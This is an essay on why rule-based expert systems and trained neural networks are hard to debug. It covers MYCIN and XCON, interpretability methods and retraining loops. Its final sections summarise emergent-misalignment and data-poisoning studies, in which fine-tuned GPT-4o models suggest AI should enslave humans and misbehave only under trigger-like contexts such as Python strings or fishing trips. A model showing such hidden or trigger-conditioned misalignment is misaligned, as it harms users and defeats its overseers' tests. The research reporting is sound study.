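Suppose a programmer adds a harmless-looking condition to Rule A, requiring that the cabinet have a power supply. Rule A then matches a fact that Rule B doesn't, so neither rule is a special case of the other any longer, and OPS4 has to choose between them in some other way. If it chooses Rule A, the program stops with boards left over. An engineer could see from a record of the run that Rule A ended the task too early. But to understand why this had never happened before, the engineer would need to know how OPS4 chooses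 between rules, which isn't written in either rule.

In principle any two rules could interact like this, and there are about 31,000 pairs among 250 rules and about 19 million among 6,200. McDermott kept most pairs from interacting by grouping the rules by task. But the grouping also let him leave out conditions about the state of the configuration that a rule's task already implied. Anyone who edited the rule later had to know the omitted conditions.

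Yen and colleagues found that a major cause of such problems in large rule bases is that the rules usually don't make clear what job they do. DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME (short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), and rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and colleagues could assess only RIME's potential, because DEC was still writing the new version of XCON.

Yen and colleagues' own system, CLASP, shows one way to make a program's choices explicit. A CLASP rule only calls a named operation. One rule calls "display status" whenever the driver's door of a car is open. Separate pieces of code, called methods, carry out the operation, and one of them might warn about low tyre pressure. The programmer states whether CLASP should run every method that applies or only the most specific one, so a maintainer can read that choice. OPS4 made that kind of choice by built-in rules of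 thumb.

DEC could plan a rewrite because its programmers could read the old rules and work out what each was for. With a neural network, engineers would have to discover what the weights do before they could plan a rewrite.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

Size was not the only source of trouble, because people also struggled with MYCIN's much smaller rule base. William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later worked on a program that used its rules to teach medical students. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, concluded that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. He blamed this on knowledge that the authors had used when they wrote the rules but had not recorded. One of his examples was this rule:

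- Rule 535: IF the infection is meningitis AND only circumstantial evidence is available AND the meningitis is bacterial AND the patient is over 17 AND the patient is an alcoholic, THEN there is evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The rule lists five conditions, but only the last is evidence for these particular bacteria. MYCIN asked the doctor for facts as it needed them, and the age condition was there to stop it from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Swapping the last two conditions would leave the rule logically the same, but MYCIN could then ask that question about children.

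The first three conditions controlled the order of the diagnosis. When MYCIN reached a condition it had not yet settled, it tried every rule relevant to the wider question. To test whether the meningitis was bacterial, for example, it tried all the rules about types of meningitis. Because the condition about meningitis came before the one about bacteria, MYCIN worked from broad categories to narrow ones. About 40 rules had a similar structure. Together they formed a diagnostic strategy that did not appear explicitly in any rule. Changing it would have meant reconstructing the strategy from the pattern and then editing the rules one by one.

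MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, however, and the numbering was arbitrary. An outsider could not tell from a printout that the order of conditions within a rule was deliberate and the order of the rules was not.

The rules also left out the reasons for them. One rule stopped MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that he had understood all the words in this rule but not why it was correct. The rule exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule should be broken if the infection might kill the child. Without the reason, it is hard to tell whether MYCIN is wrong to withhold the drug from a very sick child.

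Clancey responded by reorganising MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy separate, in general rules such as one for pursuing unusual causes of a disease after the common ones. Its builders needed many hours with the people who had written the old rules to work out what those rules were for.

This supports Clancey's claim that outsiders found the rules hard to modify, although the evidence is experience with one system, not an experiment comparing outsiders with the authors. It also shows that MYCIN's maintainers had the advantage of being able to ask the authors what a condition was for, whereas nobody chose the weights of a trained network.

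### Whether the rule format helps

Leonardo Bottaci's doctoral thesis, *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1985), examined the common claim that knowledge is convenient to modify when it is written as rules. He defined a precise kind of convenient change, which he called an extension, and then looked at which systems allowed it.

Bottaci began with small programs that found routes between towns. NAVIGATE-1 used rules, and some changes to it were inconvenient. NAVIGATE-2 also used rules but organised the knowledge differently, which made it easier to modify. NAVIGATE-3 held the same knowledge as NAVIGATE-2 in frames, which are records with a named slot for each property of a thing, and it was also extensible. He repeated the exercise with three programs about micro-organisms. He concluded that rules are no more or less extensible than other representations, and that extensibility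 depends on whether the knowledge is suitably organised.

Bottaci also compared two real expert systems with their successors: MYCIN with NEOMYCIN, and PUFF, which diagnosed lung diseases, with CENTAUR. He concluded from these comparisons that even an extensible system can be hard to modify in practice if it does not represent its organisation clearly.

The thesis is good evidence that if-then rules are not enough to make a system easy to change. It is weaker evidence that symbols make no difference, because all of Bottaci's programs, including the ones that used frames, were symbol systems with names chosen by people. He also reached his conclusions by analysing the programs, not by timing other people as they tried to modify them.

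### Taking away the labels

Since 2022, AI researchers have debated a more general argument, that people can read symbolic models mainly because of the labels. In a small causal model of a garden, for example, the season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely someone is to turn on the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the path wet, and a wet path may be slippery. The model consists of these five variables, arrows from causes to effects, and numbers for how likely each effect is given its causes.

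If we replace every name with a random string, so that "rain" becomes K7 and "wet path" becomes Q2, the model still does exactly the same calculations. A reader can see that K7 makes Q2 more likely, but can't judge whether that is right without knowing what K7 and Q2 stand for. To find out, they would have to compare the values of K7 with events in the world. Researchers face much the same task when they try to work out what a neuron responds to.

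The same thing would happen to MYCIN. With random labels, the medical core of Rule 535 would be something like "IF P9, THEN there is evidence for V3 (0.3)". A record full of such rules would have been useless to the expert in the TEIRESIAS session. Clancey pointed out that MYCIN didn't understand what alcoholism was anyway, and wondered in what sense its rules made their meaning explicit. The rule base didn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

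Labels can also become misleading. Clancey found that MYCIN's developers had gradually stretched the term "significance" to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. MYCIN could still give correct answers, but the rules that used the term became vague, which made them harder to understand and modify. Clancey first thought a more principled design would prevent this stretching, but by 1993 he believed it was an inherent part of how representations change.

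Still, the labels in a hand-built system are evidence of what its rules are for. The person who wrote "alcoholic" in Rule 535 had alcoholics in mind when choosing the other conditions and the numbers. MYCIN also used the word when it questioned the doctor, and the doctor's answer connected it to a real patient. Networks have labels like this for their inputs and outputs, but usually not for the units in between. The label that drifted in MYCIN, "significance", belonged to an intermediate conclusion and not to something a doctor could look up, which may be why it drifted.

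The argument also depends on how many parts each system needs. Suppose a symbolic model can do a job with five unlabelled variables, while a network needs 5,000 unlabelled units. Working out what five variables mean might take an afternoon, so the symbolic model is clearly easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion instead, the symbolic model is still smaller, but nobody could read either one. Nobody knows how small a symbolic model could be and still do the tasks that large networks now do.

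A causal model keeps some of its structure even without its variable names. In the garden model, each variable depends directly only on the variables with arrows pointing to it, and standard procedures use these dependencies to calculate the probabilities. If researchers found that part of a trained network was running such a procedure on such a model, they would learn a lot about the network, even if they couldn't say what the variables meant. Anyone who builds the causal model directly knows its structure and the procedure from the start.

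The label argument is probably right that much of the readability comes from names, but the difference it points to is between systems built by hand and systems learned by a program. The hand-designed exclusive-or network described earlier is about as easy to follow as the two rules, because a person decided what each unit was for. If a program learned a huge causal model from data and invented its own variables, those variables would be symbols without names. In practice, though, people wrote the rules in systems like MYCIN and XCON, while training sets the weights in neural networks, so an engineer who has to fix either kind of system will still find names in the rules and not in the weights.

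### When readable models get too large

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that decision trees, lists of rules and linear models are not inherently interpretable, though people often describe them that way. If they are large enough, they can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an answer. If every path through the tree has 20 tests, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible end points. Nobody could read the whole tree or predict from reading it how it would treat an unusual case. But a person can trace a wrong answer back through its 20 tests, and changing the answer at one end point affects only the inputs that reach it. So a tree can be far too large to understand and still be fairly easy to debug, at least if its tests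 have meaningful names.

Size is more of a problem for a linear model. A model with 100,000 inputs has 100,000 weights, one for each input. Each weight belongs to a named input, but a wrong answer may be the sum of thousands of small contributions, none of which looks wrong by itself. Changing one weight affects every case in which its input isn't zero. In this respect a large linear model is more like a neural network than like a rule base.

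No single person understands every part of a modern game engine, and some of its variables no longer mean quite what their names suggest. Teams still maintain large hand-written programs like this because each programmer can work on one part without knowing all the others. XCON became hard to maintain partly because its rules were harder to separate. This suggests that the difficulty of debugging a large symbol system depends on how much its parts rely on each other, as well as on how many there are.

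To test whether large symbol systems are as hard to debug as neural networks, researchers would need a symbol system and a network that did the same job equally well, so that they could plant faults in both and time people looking for them. This is impossible at the scale of a large language model, because no hand-built symbol system can do what such a model does. XCON had 6,200 rules and only configured computers. Even systems of that kind were rare. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a system that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed observing parameters, and calls it one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation. The rule bases that people did maintain got harder to change as they grew, but the claim that a much larger one would be as hard to debug as a neural network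 is an extrapolation.

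## The case that trained networks can be read

Many researchers accept that a rule is easier to read than a weight, but think a network's knowledge has parts that a person could find and name with the right methods, even though nobody named them in advance. In their field, mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out the computations inside a trained network from its weights and activations. If they succeed, an engineer could trace a wrong answer back through a network much as MYCIN's expert traced one back through the rules.

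### Sparse autoencoders

From 2023, much of the field relied on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to describe the first network's activations as a short list of features. The method assumes superposition, meaning that the first network represents more features than it has neurons, so researchers look for the directions that represent features instead of reading single neurons.

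Researchers build and use one in five steps:

1. Run the trained network on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer. Each word, or piece of a word, gives a list x of n numbers.
2. Feed x into the autoencoder, whose hidden units usually far outnumber the n neurons. Each hidden unit is a candidate feature, with activation fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where eᵢ is the unit's list of weights and bᵢ its bias.
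3. Rebuild the original activations by giving each feature a direction dᵢ and adding the directions up in proportion to the features' activations: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the weights, biases and directions so as to reduce L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).
5. Collect the passages on which each feature is most active, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.

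In the formula for L, |x − x̂|² is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Every direction dᵢ must have length 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

The pentagon network described earlier, which packed five features into two dimensions, shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the autoencoder has found the five directions, and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. The autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly from the first feature alone, at 1, or from the two neighbouring features, at 1.62 each. The feature activations add up to 1 in the correct description and 3.24 in the incorrect one, so the penalty favours the correct one.

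But when the first and third features are both present, each with a value of 1, the network's activations are identical to those for the second feature alone at 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the true description and only 0.62λ for the false one, so the autoencoder will report the second feature, which is absent, and miss the two that are present. Collisions this exact should be much rarer in a layer with thousands of neurons, but the method still depends on features being sparse. The penalty also makes readings slightly too low. With λ at 0.2, the best reading for a single feature whose true value is 1 is 0.9.

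### Tracing one answer through a network

A list of active features is like a list of the facts in MYCIN's memory without the rules that connected them. To find a fault, an engineer also needs to know which features caused which. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for finding these causal links, called circuit tracing.

It uses a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, while a transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. Anthropic's researchers replaced the neurons throughout a model with transcoder features. For each prompt, they added a correction for the features' errors so that the substitute gave exactly the same answer as the original. They also kept attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as it had been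 on that prompt.

With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a constant. A program can calculate all these effects and discard the small ones, leaving a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through features, to the answer.

For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital city. These and the Texas features together led to "Austin", although the graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

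This is close to what TEIRESIAS displayed. "Texas" is an intermediate conclusion, like "Enterobacteriaceae" in MYCIN. If the model had given a wrong city, an engineer could have checked whether it got the state wrong or only the capital. The swap also shows that the model used the Texas features to reach its answer, which a label alone would not show.

In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on this research, compares it to biology. Researchers see which parts of a model are active, guess what one of them does, then turn it off and check whether the behaviour stops. Ameisen says the researchers found this way that models often work out what they will say several words ahead, although they produce one token at a time.

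However, a graph explains only one answer to one prompt, and Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the graphs held attention fixed, they also couldn't explain why the model had moved information from one word to another. And if much of an answer came from the correction, the graph left that part unexplained.

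### What autoencoder features miss

Sparse autoencoders looked less promising by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, reports that different teams got different features from the same model. Features were also vaguer than their labels suggested. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. In practical uses such as lie detection, features generally failed to beat simpler methods.

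*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes several limits of the approach. One is that the reconstruction loses too much information. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A fault could easily lie in the information that was lost. Autoencoders also assume that every feature is a direction in the space of activations, and they divide up the activations without explaining the mechanism that produced them.

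The assumption about straight directions fails in some cases. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability startup Goodfire, reports that language models represent the months of the year as a loop. It also describes a curve along which a model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other. An autoencoder split this curve into more than 20 features, with labels such as "Words beginning with the prefix 'morph'" and "The token 'Horde'". Each label may be accurate for its piece of the curve, but an engineer trying to find out why the model wrote a bad rhyme would see no mention of rhyme.

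Another problem is that the standard summary scores for features, including scores for how well a written description fits a feature, can look similar whether or not the model has learned anything. Some researchers found this by training autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. One possible reason is that the text itself is made up of many sparse features, which a random network largely preserves. The word "Horde" produces its own pattern of activations even in an untrained network, so an autoencoder can find a "Horde" feature there.

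Some features of trained models clearly come from what the models learned, but a good score can't show which ones. Replacing the Texas features with California features is a much better test, because no swap of features would make a random network answer "Sacramento".

### Networks trained to have few connections

In November 2025 OpenAI researchers tried to make networks easier to read by training transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with nearly all of their weights set to zero. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one job over many neurons.

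The researchers found the circuit for a task by removing as much of the network as they could while it still did the task. One task was to close a string in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit was small enough to describe in full. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. Attention then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string, where the model produced the matching mark. The circuit worked with the rest of the network removed, and the network failed at the task when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections.

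In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that for 12 to 31% of the individual weights in a sparse transformer, a single short description covered what the weight did in the network. That share is much higher than in an ordinary network, but most of the weights still had no such description.

In OpenAI's experiments with sparse training, a network of a given size made worse predictions when more of its weights were zero. Making the network bigger partly offset this, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and large language models have billions or more. Sparse training also doesn't help an engineer fix an ordinary network that is already in use. It is closer to what Digital Equipment Corporation did when it rewrote XCON in a clearer language, except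 that the sparse network can do much less than an ordinary one.

### Taking the weights apart

Another approach works on ordinary networks but divides up their weights instead of their activations. Goodfire explains that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately show what computation produced them. The weights determine that computation.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for dividing a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights. Reproducing what the network does on any one input should require as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible.

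A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the idea. Its four weights are

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 1 |
| Second output | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the layer only ever receives inputs in the proportions (1, 1) or (1, −1). For (1, 1) it gives (4, 4), and for (1, −1) it gives (2, −2). All four weights contribute to both answers, so no single weight has a job of its own. But the weights are the sum of two simpler sets:

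| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to the first output | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Weights to the second output | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

Component A gives (4, 4) for the input (1, 1) and nothing for (1, −1). Component B gives nothing for (1, 1) and (2, −2) for (1, −1). Each component handles one of the two inputs, so an engineer who got a wrong answer for (1, −1) would know to look at B.

Nobody knows the components of a real network beforehand, so a program has to search for them. It proposes a way to divide the network, removes the components that seem not to matter for a given input, and checks that the network's output stays the same. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower without making it fall.

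The check has to be strict, because removing two components that matter may leave the output unchanged if their effects cancel. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) therefore developed an adversarial version, which looks for the removals that do the most damage. They used it on a small language model and drew graphs of how the components produced particular answers. Unlike most earlier methods, theirs could also divide up the attention layers, which circuit tracing had held fixed.

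In their summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers report that the adversarial check mattered a good deal for identifying which components actually caused an answer. They think this casts doubt on many of the circuits found by other methods. They also consider the approach more or less ready for larger models, but the results so far come from a small one.

### The dispute over "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

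Autoencoders and weight decomposition are both based on the idea that neurons are the wrong units to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neurons had been the right units all along. He had helped to create the opposite view, as one of the researchers who made the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 famous as a neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

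Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. Cammarata said it took him about five seconds to notice this, after he had studied the model for thousands of hours.

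One worry is that people can find something in common between almost any set of things if they try hard enough. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, which seem unrelated until someone points out that Italy produces all of them. The V-shape account is better than a lucky guess because it also covers pool tables, which have nothing to do with cats or cars, and correctly excludes round things.

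The neuron can still serve as an example, though. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, which share the V shape, so its activity alone doesn't show which of the two the network has detected.

Cammarata's broader claim is that different things come to share a neuron through "recursive generalization", in which the neuron starts with one job during training and develops others from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final list looks arbitrary, but someone who watched the neuron develop could explain every item. On the superposition account, by contrast, the things a neuron responds to need have nothing in common, so an engineer who knows one can infer almost nothing about the others.

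He gives another example in a passage quoted on the blog thezvi. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. The mixture seemed arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the web addresses and found words containing "pr".

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, a network in whose last layer researchers had found almost no readable neurons. He kept the size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that engineers had since adopted to help deep networks learn. He found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition would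 suggest.

This undermines InceptionV1 as evidence of superposition. Elhage and colleagues have still produced superposition in very small networks, and the finding may not extend to language models, which have to deal with far more kinds of thing than an image classifier does.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In models like this one, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that is nearly closed most of the time. The other can be positive or negative, so when the gate is open the neuron can be strongly active in either direction. Each direction is called a "neuron pole", and a neuron's two poles can have different jobs. In the audit, about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

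People soon compared these figures with a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023, which could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he has since returned to that model and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

| Model | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
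|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons that a written description explained well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, and the first is a share of neurons while the second is a share of poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron. In the Qwen audit, a neuron with a different function at each pole counts as two successes, even though the neuron as a whole has two functions.

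The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same model, and the second, from a sample of 500, has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But they measure different things. In 2023 a language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each word, and the score depended on how well the predictions matched the actual activity. A neuron with one main meaning can still fail that test if the description is poor or if its weaker activations follow some other pattern. Cammarata himself says that the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. So some of the improvement comes from better tools and some from an easier standard, and the figures don't show how much comes from each.

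Reactions varied widely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of the essay's example neurons still had more than one meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, replied with a sceptical parable. According to thezvi, Yudkowsky seemed to have become only slightly less pessimistic.

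### The evidence that followed

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and partly answered the complaint about loose definitions by testing whether descriptions of neurons could predict anything.

To test how much weak activations matter, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run of the model, which increased its average prediction error by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by their function in the network. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

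Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and used the descriptions in three tests. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the third test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at most.

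The 95% figure is the least impressive of these, because it is fairly easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. The replacement test is harder to pass and more useful, because it checks whether the description captures the part of the neuron's behavior that the rest of the network depends on. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic, so their position is more moderate than the essay's title suggests.

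Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about password cracking and on one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John", because the password cracker is John the Ripper and the Bible question is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if only its activations are considered. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

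They also looked at how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as one would expect from a distributed representation. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. If this holds more widely, knowledge can be spread out and still be readable. An engineer would have to read many neurons to learn how a model reached a wrong answer, but would at least find related concepts in them.

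### From single neurons to the whole network

To debug a network, people need to know what its parts do together. Nanda gave Hindustan Times a deliberately odd example: a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Someone with accurate descriptions of both neurons would still not know about the plan.

If Cammarata is right, a large language model resembles a rule base with millions of readable rules. That would be much better than millions of unreadable ones, but engineers would still have to find out how the rules interact, which XCON's maintainers found difficult with only 6,200 readable rules.

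Small gaps also add up in a large model. A million neurons have two million poles, so 2 to 4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. Faults often show up in unusual cases, which averages can hide. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a second, rare function related to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would be right nearly every time, but it would mislead someone investigating a strange answer about a tornado.

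Cammarata thinks these problems will shrink as the work goes on. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the others can be, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one thing in it, such as deception. He calls the idea that this might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative". Nanda had become less ambitious before the essay appeared. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models completely, and the aim they discussed was to identify perhaps 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and fill the gaps with other methods.

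Partial understanding of a network can already be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors without extra training. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which people can use without understanding how they work.

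## The case that testing and retraining can do without inspection

Many engineers never try to interpret the weights of the neural networks they work on. When a network gives a wrong answer, they change its training data, retrain it and test the result. If that works well enough, it hardly matters whether anyone can read the weights.

### Correcting the examples instead of the rules

This view is older than today's large networks. In the 1980s researchers began to build expert systems whose knowledge base was a network trained on past cases, which spared them the slow work of extracting rules from experts. *Neural Networks and Database Systems* (Schikuta, 2008) argued that such a system would also be easier to maintain. Because rules interact, developers have to debug a rule base after every change. With a network, they add or correct training examples instead, and the training algorithm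 "itself keeps the knowledge base consistent".

If MYCIN had been a network of this kind, the expert who rejected *Pseudomonas* could have added the patient's record to the training data, with the right bacteria as the target, and retrained the network on all the records without working out which rule was missing. The old records need to be included because McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its old sums when it was trained only on new ones.

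But training makes a network consistent only with its examples, and only approximately. Suppose four patients have identical records, and three of them have the target 1 while the fourth, by mistake, has 0. The output that minimises the squared error is 0.75, which is between the right answer and the wrong one. Schikuta expected training algorithms to detect such contradictions easily, but did not test this. He also conceded that networks provide poor explanations for their answers, and considered this a serious shortcoming in an expert system.

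The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known modern version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*. Programmers normally write source code, which a compiler turns into machine code. Karpathy proposed that a neural network's source code is its dataset and architecture, and that training compiles them into weights. Reading the weights would then be like reading machine code, which most programmers never do. When a network fails on rare cases, engineers add more labelled examples of them. Karpathy also suggested tools for this work, such as one that flags images the network fits badly, since their labels may be wrong.

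The comparison with a compiler is only partly right. Source code determines what a program should do with every input, but a dataset does this only for the examples it contains. Two training runs can therefore produce networks that agree on all the examples and disagree on other inputs.

Karpathy admitted that networks can fail in "unintuitive and embarrassing ways", or fail silently, for example by picking up biases from their training data. He expected people to have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Over 1,000 cases, the second model would make 10 mistakes instead of 100, so it might be the better choice even if each mistake is much harder to trace. However, Karpathy expected this way of programming to spread mainly where people can evaluate the results repeatedly and easily.

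### The repair loop

In practice, debugging by retraining is a loop:

1. Collect failures from users' complaints, records of use and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
2. Turn them into training material. This can mean adding examples of good answers or changing the reward, a score that training teaches the model to increase.
3. Retrain the model.
4. Run regression tests, which check whether the new version can still do what the old one could.
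5. Release the new version, watch for new failures and start again.

With testing and retraining, developers look for better training data instead of the faulty part of the network. Someone still has to notice the failure, and the tests have to reveal any new damage from retraining.

Engineers can check whether retraining broke anything by comparing the old and new versions test by test, though only for behaviour that the tests cover. The total score isn't enough. If the old version passes 9,000 of 10,000 tests and the new one passes 9,200, retraining may have fixed 200 failures and caused none, or fixed 900 and caused 700 new ones.

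### When training on one task changes others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises the version later published in *Nature*, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

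The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Its answer to a request for philosophical thoughts, for example, included the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment and found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley's group also made two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code wasn't enough to cause the effect by itself. The group suggested that a model can make sense of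 the teaching examples without assuming that the assistant in them is malicious.

Nobody would try to fix a model by teaching it to write insecure code, so these experiments don't show that ordinary repairs have such effects. But a large batch of corrections could contain bad examples that nobody has noticed, and harmful examples need not involve code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice in various fields, including car maintenance, also made models broadly misaligned. An engineer who tested such a model only on questions about cars would miss its misalignment on other subjects.

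More training seems to reverse the effect quickly. *Persona Features* found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell by a large amount after only 40 examples. This supports the case for retraining, because a small amount of good data can affect behavior broadly, just as a small amount of bad data does.

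Dubiński and colleagues tested how complete the repair was. They took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They then asked models from three training runs the eight standard questions, 100 times each. Almost none of the answers were misaligned. But when they told the models to write their answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the coding tasks, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

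Mixing the good and bad examples, instead of training on the good ones afterwards, made the difference much larger. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the plain questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 25%. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

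Retraining on good examples was still worthwhile, since 0.41% is far below the original rate. But the standard tests missed what remained of the fault. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try Python strings and fishing trips because they had chosen the bad examples themselves. An engineer who didn't know the training data contained poisoned fish recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing.

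### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

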